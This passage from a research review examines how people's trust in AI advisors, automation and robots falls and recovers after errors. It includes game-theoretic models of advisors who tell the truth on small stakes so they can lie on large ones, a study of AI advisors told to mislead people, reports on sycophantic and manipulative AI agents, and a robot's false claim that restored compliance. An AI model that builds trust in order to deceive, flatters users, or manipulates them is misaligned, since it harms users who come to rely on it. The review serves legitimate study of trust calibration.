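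This is easier to explain if judges count the advisor as right whenever they end up agreeing with it. The always-right advisor agrees with the judge from the start in two of the four conversations and persuades the judge 83% of the time in the other two, so it would seem right in about 3.7 of the four. The always-wrong advisor agrees with the judge's mistakes in two conversations and persuades the judge 53% of the time in the other two, so it would seem right in about 3.1. A judge who started out expecting the advisor to be right 80% of the time, and gave that expectation the weight of ten observations, would end up expecting 83% from the always-right advisor and 79% from the always-wrong one. That difference would hardly show in the switch rate.

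Jones and colleagues suggest another explanation, which is that the judges were sure enough to keep their own answers but not to conclude that the advisor was unreliable. Both explanations imply that a false claim the judge rejects does little damage to the advisor's reputation unless someone else confirms that it was false.

Features of the conversation unrelated to accuracy may also have mattered. Jones and colleagues used a language model to label the tactics in 3,563 conversations. They found that judges were more likely to switch if the AI advisor's opening message flattered them, even after allowing for how the judge had begun the conversation. The researchers did not assign flattery at random, so it may not have caused the switching.

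### Error or deception

After the last conversation, judges rated how likely it was that the advisor's false statements came from honest mistakes, and how likely it was that someone had told it to mislead them, which was the true explanation. In Experiment 1, judges of the always-wrong advisor could see that it was unreliable but not why. They gave the two explanations almost equal ratings, 5.7 for mistakes and 5.9 for deception on a scale from 1 to 7.

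Judges could not tell from the record alone whether the advisor was deceiving them. An advisor that was guessing would get all four two-option questions wrong only one time in 16, which suggests a systematic cause. But these questions misled many people, so an honest advisor could have made the same mistakes on all four. In Experiment 3, judges without feedback still rated the always-wrong conversational advisor as more deceptive than the always-right one.

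How far a judge should generalise from bad advice depends on whether the advisor made a mistake or misled the judge on purpose. A mistake about the physics of balloons is weak evidence of whether the advisor can be trusted on tax. Deliberate deception gives the judge reason to doubt the advisor on every subject, especially those where the judge can't check its answers.

### Expectations after each answer

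Jones and colleagues inferred trust mainly from one decision at the end of a short record. In the simulated assistant experiment described earlier, Biswas and colleagues asked people for their expectations after every round. In each round, before seeing the assistant's answer, participants also chose whether to answer themselves or let the assistant answer for them.

In their reanalysis, Biswas and colleagues plotted each reported change in expectation against the change that Bayes' rule required. A slope of 1 would mean full learning. The slope was 0.494 for all reports, 0.719 for sequences in which the participant moved the slider at least twice, and 0.949 for the roughly one-third of reports that showed any change.

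The higher slope is calculated only from reports that changed, so it can't show that people learn almost perfectly whenever they pay attention. Suppose the evidence warrants a change of 5 points each time, but a participant's real expectation changes by only 2.5. If the participant moves the slider only in steps of 5, about half the reports will show no change and half a change of 5. The slope is 0.5 across all reports and 1 among those that changed, although the participant always learned half as much as the evidence warranted.

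A person whose report doesn't change may therefore have changed their belief slightly, or may have learned nothing from that answer, so Biswas and colleagues treat the 0.949 as a description of the data. To distinguish the two, researchers would need to measure expectations more finely, or pay people for accurate ones, and see how many of the unchanged reports began to change.

Participants were more likely to move the slider when a result was further from what they had expected. For surprises of the same size, errors were somewhat more likely than correct answers to prompt a change. Participants may have paid more attention to errors, but those who already reported high expectations also had less room to raise them. Participants moved the slider about 37% of the time in the first three rounds of a task and about 30% of the time later on. Confidence, knowledge of AI and general trust in automation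 were weak predictors of who would leave the slider unchanged throughout a task.

Expectations also carried over between the three tasks, which participants did in varying order. Each additional 10 points of expectation at the end of one task was associated with about 3 additional points at the start of the next, or 4 in a simpler analysis. Two people who finished the grammar task at 40% and 80% would therefore begin travel planning about 12 points apart. Two errors would lower expectations by roughly the same amount for someone who started at 80% and gave that starting expectation the weight of ten observations.

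Part of such a correlation could come from some people being more optimistic than others in every task. People who scored one point higher on a five-point scale of general trust in automation began each task with expectations about 8 points higher. But the assistant's actual accuracy in one task also predicted expectations in the next, though it no longer did once the analysis accounted for what participants had come to believe. This suggests that experience in one task affected later expectations by changing participants' beliefs about the assistant.

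Biswas and colleagues treat this carry-over as a bias because the assistant's accuracy in one task was unrelated to its accuracy in another. But the participants had no way of knowing that, and a system that plans trips well may also read pictures well, so some carry-over is reasonable, even if 3 points in 10 turns out to be too much. When people use an assistant for many purposes, the trust it earns on easy requests will partly carry over to harder ones, and a failure at grammar can keep people from giving it other tasks it would have done well.

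Expectations had a modest effect on delegation. A 10-point rise in expected accuracy increased the odds of delegating by about 21%, while a 10-point rise in participants' confidence in their own ability reduced the odds by about 14%. For someone who delegates half the time, the first change would raise the rate to 55% and the second would lower it to 46%. One disappointing answer would therefore rarely stop such a person from using the assistant.

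### An AI system that corrects an expert

People also receive AI advice through professionals who use it. If the AI catches a professional's mistake, the client might trust the AI more, or might only trust the professional less.

Kim, Daneshi and colleagues (2026), in *Asymmetric Trust Effects of Corrective AI in Expert Advisory Workflows*, ran an experiment with 157 people who played students choosing courses with the help of a simulated human advisor. In half the versions, the advisor failed to notice that a course was not allowed. The advisor then discovered the error by checking a rule book, by asking an AI assistant to check, or through an automatic warning from the assistant. Every student ended up with a valid timetable but could not check it.

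Participants who saw an error rated the advisor as less expert, less honest and less well-meaning, and were less willing to use the advisor again. Their trust in the AI assistant did not differ reliably from that of people who saw no error, even though the assistant had caught the error. Whether the advisor had asked for the check also made no clear difference. The loss of trust was smallest on average when the warning came automatically, but this could have been chance.

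Kim and colleagues interpret this as a sign that people hold the human responsible, whatever the AI system contributes. Simply counting successes and errors could produce the same asymmetry. If participants initially expected both to be right 80% of the time, and gave that expectation the weight of ten observations, one error would lower their estimate for the advisor to 73%, while one successful catch would raise their estimate for the assistant to only 82%. An increase that small would be very hard to detect with the 109 people who rated the assistant. A longer series in which the assistant caught many errors, and sometimes missed one or raised a false alarm, would show whether people eventually gave it credit.

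### Weeks of use

All of these experiments took place in a single sitting, whereas people may use an AI assistant for years. *Open Questions Towards Skill-Sustaining Reliance in Reflective AI Engagement* (2026) reviews the small body of work on repeated use. Kahr and colleagues found that trust over a series of legal decisions depended on the AI system's accuracy, the type of explanation it gave and when its errors occurred. In another study, experts came to trust a system over time even though they knew it was imperfect. Its performance, consistency and openness all seemed to matter.

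Researchers have begun to follow users for several weeks. *Longitudinal Study on Social and Emotional Use of AI Conversational Agent* (2025) had one group use an assigned AI system for ten minutes a day over about five weeks. The final survey included a question about whether participants now relied on AI for important life decisions. *How AI Companionship Develops* (2025) tracked people's views of a study chatbot each week for four weeks, because a shorter period could miss nonlinear changes.

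*Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026) reports the largest of these experiments. The researchers randomly assigned 1,400 US adults to a sycophantic AI system (one that flatters its users and tends to agree with them), a challenging one, a neutral one or none. Those with an AI system had 12 conversations with it about personal problems over three weeks. Each week, they reported whether they would rather take such problems to an AI system or to a person.

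This weekly measure could show whether people come to prefer an AI advisor as they get to know it and whether flattery speeds that up, but not whether the preference is deserved. Advice about a personal problem rarely has an answer that researchers can mark right or wrong. A study of how trust survives errors over several weeks would need questions with known answers and errors placed early for some users and late for others.

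Relying on an AI system for months could also weaken people's own judgement. *Open Questions Towards Skill-Sustaining Reliance* points out that studies of trust and reliance do not measure this effect. If it occurs, greater reliance could be a reasonable response to declining skill. By the formula for the best weight on advice, a judge who starts out as accurate as the advisor should give the advice a weight of 0.5. If the judge's error variance then doubles, the best weight rises to 0.67, although the advisor has not improved.

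## Simulator and robot studies of failure and recovery

In simulator and robot studies, a person works with an automated aid that fails when the researchers choose, and rates the aid repeatedly before and after the failure. The researchers can then trace how trust falls and recovers, which they couldn't do from a single choice after a block of practice rounds. The aid usually performs a task, such as running a pump or leading the way, instead of giving an opinion, so people rely on it by leaving it in charge or following it.

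### Faults in a simulated plant

Lee and Moray published the founding experiment of this kind in 1992. People ran a simulated pasteurization plant with two pumps and a heater, and could control each by hand or leave it on automatic. According to *Toward quantifying trust dynamics* (2021), the operators' trust fell sharply after a pump failed to respond accurately on trials 26 and 40.

The first fault came after 25 trials, a much longer record than the six forecasts that preceded the bad one in Prahl and Van Swol's experiment. Suppose an operator began by expecting the pump to work 80% of the time, as firmly as if that figure were based on ten observations, and then counted 25 successes. One fault should lower that expectation by less than 3 points. A sharp fall in trust suggests that operators did more than add one failure to a tally. They may reasonably have suspected that the pump had broken.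 The comparison is loose, however, because a trust rating is not an estimate of probability.

Lee and Moray described the rise and fall of trust with an equation in which current trust depends on earlier trust, the plant's performance and any faults. A simplified version is:

trust now = a × trust on the last trial + b × performance now − cost of a fault, if there is one

The version in *Dynamic Human Trust Modeling of Autonomous Agents With Varying Capability and Strategy* (2024) also includes performance on the previous trial. Because faults have their own term, a fault can lower trust even if the plant's output doesn't suffer. Similarly, *Survey of Human Models for Verification of Human-Machine Systems* (2023) reports that in other early process-control experiments, temporary errors eroded trust even when they had no long-term consequences for the system.

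In an invented example of the equation, trust and performance run from 0 to 100, a = 0.6, b = 0.4, each fault lowers trust by 20 points, and performance stays at 80. Trust settles at 80. One fault lowers it to 60, and over the next three trials it climbs back to 68, 73 and 76. If a second fault comes on the trial right after the first, trust drops to 48. If it comes several trials later, trust drops only to about 59, because it has had time to recover.

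The equation therefore works much like the rule that moves trust by a fixed fraction after each answer. Trust falls after a fault even when the advisor has a long good record, but it can recover from any single fault. Two faults in one sequence are weak evidence that real operators behave this way over hundreds of trials.

Later models relax the assumption that everyone responds to good and bad performance by the same rule. *Trust Modeling and Estimation in Human-Autonomy Interactions* (2025) switches between several linear equations, with separate coefficients for each person. One equation can then describe how trust falls quickly after poor performance, while another describes how it rises slowly after good performance.

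Trust alone did not determine whether operators used the automatic controls. Lee and Moray proposed that the choice also depends on operators' confidence in their own ability to run the plant by hand. An operator who trusts a pump less after a fault may still leave it on automatic if manual control seems harder. *The dynamics of trust*, which reports two further process-control experiments, compared automation with human partners. In the first experiment, people gave more tasks to partners they trusted, whether human or automated, but the link between trust and delegation was weaker with human partners.

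### Early and late failures

Neither counting nor the plant equation predicts that a failure at the start, before an aid has proved itself, will do more lasting damage than a later one, though such an effect seems natural. A judge who counts ends up with the same expectation whatever the order of the answers. Under the plant equation, early and late errors reduce trust by about the same amount, and a late error leaves trust lower at the end only because there has been no time to recover.

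An early failure could still do lasting damage to trust if it led people to stop using the aid. Muir and Moray found that operators used automation they trusted and did the work by hand when they distrusted it. Operators who stopped using the automation would miss the successes that could restore their trust, as would a judge who drops an advisor too soon. Muir and Moray also found that operators monitored automation less when they trusted it, so a late fault may go unnoticed.

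The plant and robot experiments here don't establish whether early failures do more lasting damage to trust than late ones. A proper test would move the same failure to different points in otherwise identical sequences and measure trust after the same number of good trials. Lee and Moray's design doesn't allow this comparison, because operators had already seen the first fault when they met the second. Kahr and colleagues' work on legal decisions, mentioned earlier, did find that trust depended partly on when errors occurred.

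### Apologies and promises

People may regain trust in an aid that has failed if it performs well again, but this takes time and requires them to keep using it. Robinette, Howard and Wagner (2016), in *Timing is Key for Robot Trust Repair*, tested whether a short message could restore trust faster.

In a computer simulation, a robot guided each participant through a virtual office building to a meeting room, either directly or by a detour through and around another room. A fire alarm then sounded, and participants had 30 seconds to get out. The robot pointed to an unmarked exit, while a clearly visible sign pointed to another exit about as far away. Of the people the robot had guided directly, 71% followed it, compared with 24% of those it had taken on a detour. Most people who ignored the robot took the exit on the sign. Because they had this obvious alternative, a moderate loss of trust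 could have been enough to change their choice.

In six other groups, the robot took the detour and then showed a speech bubble, either when it arrived at the meeting room or during the emergency. The table compares each group with the 58 people who saw the detour but no speech bubble.

| Message | When it appeared | People | Did more people follow the robot? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Empty bubble | During the emergency | 38 | Not reliably (p = 0.11) |
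| Promise to guide better next time | After the detour | 25 | Not reliably (p = 0.14) |
| Apology for the delay | After the detour | 34 | Not reliably (p = 0.09) |
| Promise to guide better this time | During the emergency | 33 | Yes (p < 0.001) |
| Apology for the delay | During the emergency | 34 | Yes (p < 0.001) |
| Claim that the robot's exit was closer | During the emergency | 41 | Yes (p < 0.001) |

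Robinette, Howard and Wagner conclude that the timing of a message is critical. After any of the three messages given during the emergency, people followed the robot about as often as they followed one that had made no detour. Messages given earlier had no reliable effect. Their explanation is that a promise about "this time" is concrete, while "next time" may never come.

The evidence for a timing effect is stronger for promises than for apologies. The late promise worked significantly better than the early one (p = 0.003), but the late and early apologies did not differ significantly (p = 0.09). The wording of the promise also changed with its timing, so either could explain the difference.

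The exclusions are a larger worry. Of the 450 participants who remained after earlier checks, the researchers dropped the 29% who couldn't identify the robot's message afterwards. The two groups without messages kept 56 and 58 people, about what you'd get by dividing 450 equally into eight groups. If the other groups started at about the same size, the early-promise group lost more than half of its participants. The people who remained had paid attention to the robot, which may have made them more willing to follow it.

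The claim about the closer exit was also untrue, since both exits were about equally far away, but participants accepted it without checking. A message can evidently restore people's reliance on a robot without giving them any better reason for it. This is useful if the robot has corrected its fault but dangerous otherwise.

This experiment borrowed its methods from research on trust between people. Robinette and colleagues describe a money game by Schweitzer and colleagues in which players forgave a partner's honest mistake if the partner promised to do better, while an apology without a promise had no effect. They also cite an experiment by Peter Kim, Kurt Dirks and colleagues about job candidates who had done something wrong in a previous job. Admitting ignorance of a law helped somewhat when the fault was one of competence, and blaming pressure from a boss was effective when the fault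 was one of integrity. Blaming someone else is different from denying the fault. The robot experiment did not test denials or explanations of the error, since the remark about the closer exit was a reason to follow the robot now.

The virtual fire ended when participants reached an exit or ran out of time, so no participant saw whether the robot kept its promise over several rounds. A broken promise could damage trust more than the same failure without one, because the person learns that the robot's assurances are unreliable as well as its guidance. Testing this prediction would require an experiment in which a robot fails, promises to improve and fails again.

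### A second failure

In *Impact of Robot Facial-Audio Expressions on Human Robot Trust Dynamics*, Naderi, Shojaei and colleagues (2025) studied a robot that failed twice. Thirty students worked with the four-legged robot, which had an arm, a speaker and a small screen for a face. In one task, it fetched foam bricks for a wall that the student was building. In the other, it went to the store of bricks and reported how many were left.

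In each task, the robot first succeeded and showed a happy face. It then failed, showed a sad face, apologised and asked for a second chance. Participants rated their trust after each event and again after a short pause. The table gives the average ratings, on a scale from 0 to 100.

| Moment | Fetching bricks | Counting bricks |
|---|---|---|
| Before working with the robot | 65.3 | – |
| After success | 76.5 | 74.2 |
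| After failure | 57.0 | 54.1 |
| After the apology | 65.6 | 61.8 |
| After a pause | 65.2 | 61.0 |

The apology recovered 8.6 of the 19.5 points lost in the fetching task, or 44%, and 38% of the loss in the counting task. It mostly restored ratings of the robot's manner. Friendliness and communication returned to the high 70s after the first apology, while competence and consistency reached only the low 60s. This is reasonable, since an apology is little evidence that a robot can find the right brick.

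Every participant heard the apology, so nobody knows how much trust would have returned without it. People's upset over a failure may fade within a few minutes, and those who have just heard an apology may guess that the researchers expect their trust ratings to rise.

Good performance seems to have restored at least as much trust as the apology did. Read from left to right, the table shows trust rising 9 points, from 65.2 at the end of the first task to 74.2 after success in the second, almost to its earlier peak. But Naderi and colleagues report randomising the order of the tasks, though their graph shows fetching first. If the averages combine people who did the tasks in different orders, part of that rise is not a recovery. A cleaner comparison would give one group an apology after a failure, another a successful retry and a third both.

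After each task, Naderi and colleagues also asked whether participants would give the robot another chance at a similar task. The share who agreed fell from 90% after one failure to 63% after two. Average trust at the end of each task differed by only about 4 points. A small change in trust can lead many people to refuse if they were already close to refusing, so the 27-point drop in willingness doesn't mean trust collapsed. Some of those who refused said that two errors in two simple tasks showed the robot was not reliable enough for construction work.

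With 30 people, the true figure behind the 63% could plausibly be from 46% to 78%. The participants were students at one university, more than half of them studying for a PhD, and they worked with foam bricks in a laboratory. They also lost nothing by agreeing to give the robot another chance. On a building site, a second wrong delivery could hold up a crew, so workers might refuse sooner. Workers might also be more patient with a machine that spared them heavy lifting, as 77% of the participants preferred to use the robot for fetching in future.

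The second failure also involved a different skill from the first. Someone who saw the robot bring the wrong brick and then miscount bricks has evidence of a general problem, whereas two wrong deliveries might point to a single fixable fault. The experiment can't separate the effect of the number of failures from the effect of their variety.

### Following a robot that had failed

In *Overtrust of robots in emergency evacuation scenarios*, Robinette, Li and colleagues (2016) found that people followed a real robot in a staged fire even after seeing it fail. The researchers had expected the opposite, because the robot's mistakes in online versions of the experiment had made people much less likely to follow it.

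In Georgia Tech's 2016 study *In Emergencies, Should You Trust a Robot?*, a robot marked "Emergency Guide Robot" led 42 volunteers, most of them college students, to a conference room. A hidden researcher controlled it. For some volunteers, the robot entered the wrong room and circled twice before it reached the right one. For several others, it stopped moving, and an experimenter told them it had broken down. While the volunteers read an article behind a closed door, the researchers filled the hallway with artificial smoke, which set off an alarm. When the volunteers opened the door, the robot was pointing to an exit at the back of the building, away from the marked doorway they had come in through.

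In the main experiment, all 26 participants followed the robot, including the half who had watched it perform poorly a few minutes earlier. The other 16 of the 42 participants took part in smaller tests of different failures. Robinette told R&D World (2016) that 37 of the 42 followed the robot, two waited beside it for further instructions and three left by the marked exit. *Modeling the Human-Robot Trust Phenomenon* (Wagner, Robinette and Howard, 2018) reports that 27 of the 29 who had seen a failure followed or stood by the robot, as did all 13 who had not, which is one more person than in Robinette's count.

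The groups were small, but chance can't explain the contrast with the virtual building, where 24% followed the robot after a detour. Interpreting the behaviour is harder. In the real building, 81% of participants said that following the robot meant they trusted it, but Wagner and colleagues suspect that people inferred this trust afterwards from what they had done.

Many participants may not have seen a better option. In the survey afterwards, many said they had not noticed the exit sign and had looked almost entirely at the robot. Wagner and colleagues accept that following a discredited robot may not involve trust when a person sees no other way out. In the virtual building, the exit sign was plainly visible, and most people who rejected the robot followed the sign. In an earlier online maze, by contrast, some participants who said they no longer trusted the robot kept using it because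 they thought it was better than no guidance.

Participants may instead have followed the robot because they trusted the experimenters. Some explained the smoke as part of the study, and others said they did not feel in immediate danger. The Christian Science Monitor's *Why do people trust robot rescuers more than humans?* reports two other suggestions from the researchers: that people followed out of politeness, or that they thought they had to follow to complete the experiment. Someone who assumes that a university won't put its volunteers in danger has little reason to consider the robot's record. Researchers could test this by replacing the robot with a cardboard arrow. If just as many people went to the back exit, the robot would not be the cause.

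Participants might also have thought that a robot could be poor at finding a conference room and still know the fire exits. Most of them recognised the earlier mistake but may have judged it irrelevant. Another explanation, from Georgia Tech, is that the robot became an authority figure under time pressure. Wagner and colleagues likewise cite earlier research in which people in emergencies became passive and accepted most instructions.

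The fire experiment was meant to reproduce an online result in a real building, but it did not. Other studies have found similar compliance in different settings, although none repeated the fire scenario. Wagner and colleagues describe an experiment by Salem and colleagues in which people carried out a robot's odd requests despite its earlier errors. In another experiment, a robot asked people outside a locked dormitory to let it in. Fifteen of them identified it as a possible bomb threat, and 13 of those still let it in. They plainly did not all trust the robot, which is further evidence that people can follow a machine without trusting it.

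Mistakes during the fire had more effect than mistakes before it. According to Georgia Tech, participants questioned the robot's directions only when it made obvious errors during the emergency, and even then some followed it towards a dark room blocked by furniture. In the virtual building, too, only the messages that appeared at the moment of decision clearly worked. People under time pressure may respond mainly to what is in front of them. If so, an earlier failure protects them only if something reminds them of it when they have to choose.

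## Advisors with a motive to earn trust and then mislead

Nearly all the studies so far treat a track record as evidence of competence. People may also take it as a sign that the advisor means well, but an advisor who hopes to exploit their trust later has a reason to give good advice now. *An experiment on deception, reputation and trust* (Ettinger and Jehiel, 2020) retells a story from a book by the psychologist Robert Cialdini about a waiter named Vincent. At large dinners, Vincent would tell the first guest that the starter they had chosen was not at its best that evening, and suggest a cheaper one. Once he had the table's trust, he recommended the most expensive wine.

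### Friends and enemies

Sobel's *A Theory of Credibility* (1985) models a judge who must decide whether to trust an advisor with unknown motives. The advisor may be a friend, who wants what the judge wants, or an enemy, who gains when the judge decides badly. Either way, the advisor knows the right answer, so competence is not in doubt. The advisor gives advice repeatedly, with more at stake in some rounds than in others, and the judge learns after each round whether the advice was true.

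A friend always tells the truth. An enemy has to choose when to lie, because a single lie reveals that the advisor is no friend, and the judge will ignore all later advice. The enemy therefore tells the truth while little is at stake, to keep the chance to mislead the judge later, and lies once the stakes are high enough that one lie gains more than all the later opportunities combined.

Suppose the judge starts out with a probability p that the advisor is a friend, and an enemy tells the truth in each small round with probability q. A friend is certain to produce n truthful rounds in a row, and an enemy does so with probability qⁿ. Bayes' rule then gives:

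chance that the advisor is a friend = p / [p + (1 − p) × qⁿ]

The table shows this chance for a judge who starts at 0.5.

| Chance that an enemy tells the truth in a small round | After 10 truthful rounds | After 50 | After 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.999 | over 0.999 | over 0.999 |
| 0.9 | 0.74 | 0.995 | over 0.999 |
| 0.99 | 0.53 | 0.62 | 0.73 |
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

The first row uses the same calculation as the earlier example of perfect and defective advisors. But unlike a defective advisor, which can't control how often it errs, an enemy can choose to be truthful in every small round. If it does, the judge learns nothing about the advisor's loyalty, even from a hundred truthful rounds.

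A judge who only counts right answers can therefore become badly overconfident. In the earlier counting example, ten correct answers raised the judge's expectation from 0.80 to 0.90. But if half of all advisors with such a record are enemies waiting for an important question, the chance of honest advice on that question is only 0.50.

An advisor can show competence by answering hard questions correctly, but her answers reveal her intentions only when a disloyal advisor would have gained by lying. A tax advisor who has been right about fifty filing deadlines has shown that she knows the rules, but her client still doesn't know whether she would recommend a poor investment that pays her a commission. The client would have better evidence of her loyalty if she had already advised against such an investment. Vincent imitated this kind of evidence by giving up a little money on the starter.

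### Relying on an advisor who may be an enemy

It can still make sense to rely on someone whose loyalty is doubtful. Salonen and Wiberg (1987), in *Reputation Pays*, describe a board that fills a post for five terms. One candidate is safe and worth 0.5 to the board each term. The other is worth 1 if he follows the policy the board prefers and 0 if he follows the opposite one. The board thinks there is a one-in-three chance he shares its preference, so it would choose the safe candidate if there were only one term.

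Salonen and Wiberg find a five-term equilibrium, a set of plans that neither side can improve on alone, in which the board hires the riskier candidate for the first four terms. A candidate who secretly disagrees with the board follows its policy for three terms to keep the job, and the board's estimate of the chance that he is loyal stays at one in three. In the fourth term he follows the policy half the time. If the board sees him follow it, its estimate rises to one in two. In the fifth term he does what he likes because he has no future job to protect.

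The board's expected gain is 3 from this candidate's first three terms, 2/3 from his fourth and 1/2 from his fifth, or about 4.2 in total, compared with 2.5 from the safe candidate. The board benefits from the three good terms even though they reveal nothing about his loyalty. Salonen and Wiberg suggest that an attractive enough job can keep a secret revolutionary quiet for a very long time. Sobel likewise sees his theory as a justification for long-term arrangements without binding contracts.

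The judge can also learn more by raising the stakes gradually. *Starting small to communicate* (Atakan, Koçkesen and Kubilay, 2020) models a similar problem in which the parties choose the stakes of each round, though the person with hidden motives is the one who receives the information. If the possible conflict of interest is large and that person starts with a poor reputation, the stakes start small and grow in the equilibrium that is best for both sides.

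In each round, the temptation is just large enough to make a biased advisor indifferent between acting on the bias and hiding it. Some reveal their bias, which improves the reputation of those who don't. Growing stakes keep q in the formula below 1, which a long series of trivial questions may not do. The last and largest round remains dangerous because a biased advisor no longer needs a good reputation for later rounds.

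### Honest machines and human liars

Ettinger and Jehiel tested a game like Sobel's with 417 people in Paris, most of them undergraduates. In each of 20 rounds, the advisor knew whether the right answer was 0 or 1 and sent the judge a message. The judge then chose any number from 0 to 1 and earned more the closer it was to the right answer. After choosing, the judge learned whether the message had been true. The fifth round counted five times as much as any other.

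In the main version, one advisor in five was a computer that always told the truth. The rest were people who earned more the further the judge's answer was from the right one. Judges knew how many advisors were computers and that the human ones lied in about half of their 20 messages. Judges did not know what the human advisors were paid for.

The distance between the message and the judge's choice measures how much the judge doubts the message. A judge who fully believes the message chooses a distance of 0, and one who ignores it chooses 0.5. To earn the most in a given round, the judge should set the distance equal to the chance that the message is false.

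An enemy can tell the truth four times and then lie in the fifth round. In equilibrium, 14% of human advisors do this and the others lie sooner. Both approaches earn about 238 points over the first five rounds. If every human advisor waited until the fifth round to lie, judges would learn to believe the early messages and doubt the fifth, and lying early would earn more points.

In the experiment, 28% of advisors earned the judge's trust first and lied later. They averaged 361 points, while advisors who lied sooner averaged 292. Waiting to lie should have had no advantage, but it did because judges did not guard against it.

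After seeing even one lie, judges almost ignored the advisor, with an average distance of 0.475 from the advice. This was reasonable because the computer advisors never lied. Among judges who had seen no lie, the average distance started at 0.33 and fell to just over 0.285 by the fifth round. But about half of the advisors who had been truthful four times lied in the fifth round. Human advisors who followed this plan made up 22% of all advisors, and computers made up 20%. Judges who had seen no lie were therefore not nearly suspicious enough in the fifth round, which mattered most, and too suspicious in the others.

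Of the judges who had seen four truthful messages, 57% grew steadily more trusting through the fifth round. Only 24% grew more trusting and then turned cautious in the fifth. The cautious group could expect 695 points over the five rounds, compared with 615 for the trusting group.

Ettinger and Jehiel think most judges reasoned coarsely. These judges had learned that human advisors lie half the time overall, and assumed that the advisors lie half the time in every round. In the formula, this means using 0.5 for q, when the most dangerous advisors have a q of 1. If a coarse judge starts with a one-in-five chance that the advisor is a computer, four truthful messages raise that chance to 80%. The judge then sees only a 10% chance that the fifth message is false.

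Ettinger and Jehiel's model assumes that three-quarters of both advisors and judges reason coarsely and a quarter reason strategically. Under the model, the plan should earn about 371 points, close to the actual 361. Ettinger and Jehiel chose the one-quarter figure to match the 28% of advisors who followed the plan, so the similarity of those two shares is little evidence for the model. Nearly the same share of judges turned cautious, which is better evidence.

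The other versions of the game fit less neatly.

| Version | Advisors following the plan in equilibrium | Advisors who followed it |
|---|---|---|
| Main version | 14% | 28% |
| One advisor in ten is a computer | 7.5% | 25% |
| Fifth round counts ten times as much | 18% | 19% |
| Judges know what human advisors earn money for | 14% | 19% |
| Game ends after the fifth round | 14% | 5% |

When the stakes were highest, the share almost exactly matched the equilibrium prediction. The fall to 5% in the shortest game fits neither theory. One possible reason is that the longer games gave each human advisor a fixed number of lies, from 9 to 11, and the other messages had to be true. These advisors had to send about ten true messages anyway, so they gave up little by sending four of them first. The shortest game had no such quota. Real advisors don't have one either, so the 28% may overstate how often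 people would build trust in order to betray it.

Experience helped judges. In the main version, each person played five games with new partners. In the last two games, 30% of judges who had already met an advisor who followed the plan were cautious in the fifth round, compared with 3% of those who had not. When judges also knew what the human advisors were paid for, the figures were 60% and 17%, and after the second game advisors who followed the plan no longer reliably earned more. Judges seem to have learned caution from an earlier betrayal and from knowing the advisors' motives, since the four truthful messages before the fifth round gave them no warning.

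### Deniable lies and AI players

The judges in Paris always learned whether a message was a lie. Reputation does less to keep advisors honest when they can pass off a lie as a mistake. In a financial-market experiment, Villeval and her co-authors found that people with a reputation to protect replaced detectable lies with deniable ones. The judges in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, described earlier, would have been easy to deceive this way, because even with feedback they rated honest mistakes and deception about equally likely.

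*DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026) tested an interface that discloses an AI agent's manipulative tactics. People who saw the disclosures rated the agent's good intentions at 3.51 on average, compared with 5.02 among those who did not, a difference of 0.84 standard deviations. The two groups differed less in how much they intended to rely on its advice, by 0.52 standard deviations.

General trust in AI fell in both groups. The paper attributes this drop to contact with a manipulative agent, but participants gave their final ratings after a debriefing. If the debriefing revealed the manipulation to everyone, the group without disclosures may have lost trust for that reason.

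Other researchers have language models play against each other. *When Agents Lie* (2026) cites a 2023 study by Akata and colleagues in which GPT-4, now an old model, never cooperated again after one bad interaction in a repeated two-player game. In *Trust, Lies, and Long Memories* (2026), five AI agents played Avalon, a game in which some players secretly work against the rest. The agents remembered earlier games, and those with good reputations won places on teams 46% more often.

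The program assigned roles at random in each game, so an agent's loyalty in one game did not predict its side in the next. A preference for agents with good reputations could still make sense if those reputations reflected skill. One agent did write that it was wary of repeating the mistake of "over-trusting early success". None of these experiments shows whether an AI advisor could win a person's trust on small questions and then exploit it on a large one. Putting a language model in the advisor's place in Ettinger and Jehiel's game would test this directly.

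### Dismissed for being competent

An advisor's good reputation can cause trouble even when the advisor isn't an enemy. Schottmüller (2016), in *Too good to be truthful*, a University of Copenhagen working paper, asks why people dismiss advisors they consider highly competent. In each round of his model, one of several options suits the judge and one, sometimes the same one, pays the advisor a bonus. A competent advisor has a good but imperfect idea of which option suits the judge, and an incompetent one has no idea. The judge follows the advice, sees whether it was good and decides whether to keep the advisor.

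If the judge doubts an advisor's competence, one bad result could get the advisor dismissed, so the advisor gives the best advice possible and forgoes some bonuses. An advisor with an excellent reputation has less to fear, because the judge would attribute a bad result to bad luck, and is therefore tempted to recommend whatever pays the bonus. The judge can foresee this, and limits this temptation only by sometimes dismissing the advisor after a bad result.

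Schottmüller gives an example with three options, in which a competent advisor's first choice is right for the judge 90% of the time. When the judge thinks the advisor is 35% to 75% likely to be competent, the advisor always recommends that first choice and keeps the job. Above 75%, the advisor starts to favour the bonus, and a bad result can lead to dismissal. When the judge is almost certain that the advisor is competent, the advice is right only about 34% of the time, barely better than a random guess. Whatever its reputation, even a competent advisor lasts fewer than seven rounds on average.

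The judge in this model knows about the bonus from the start, so a bad result doesn't reveal a hidden motive. In real life, judges are often unsure of an advisor's motives, so a mistake by a very capable advisor can look like bias. Suppose a judge thinks there is a 10% chance that an advisor has a private agenda and has behaved well until now to hide it. On the next question, an advisor with an agenda would give bad advice half the time. A loyal advisor of modest ability would give bad advice 30% of the time, so one piece of bad advice raises the chance of an agenda from 10% to only 16%. A loyal expert would give bad advice 1% of the time, so the same bad advice raises the chance to 85%.

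The judge's chance of getting good advice next falls just as unevenly, from 68% to 67% with the modest advisor and from 94% to 57% with the expert. A long record can therefore make a collapse worse, because it rules out the innocent explanation. Under simple counting, a long record would soften the collapse.

Trust is also harder to rebuild when people suspect an advisor of having an agenda than after a technical fault. An engineer can repair a failed pump and show that it works with a series of good trials. Good answers do little to clear the advisor, since an advisor with an agenda would give them too.

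Schottmüller's main modern example is Jack Grubman, a financial analyst whom US regulators fined $15 million and banned from the industry for life in 2003. By Schottmüller's account, Grubman recommended AT&T shares as part of a plan to get his children into a prestigious preschool. Investors stopped listening to him, but when a company hired him as a consultant a year later, its share price rose. This suggests that investors still thought he was competent, though the price could have risen for other reasons. Such cases illustrate the theory but don't test it.

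### Honest advisors, checks and shared records

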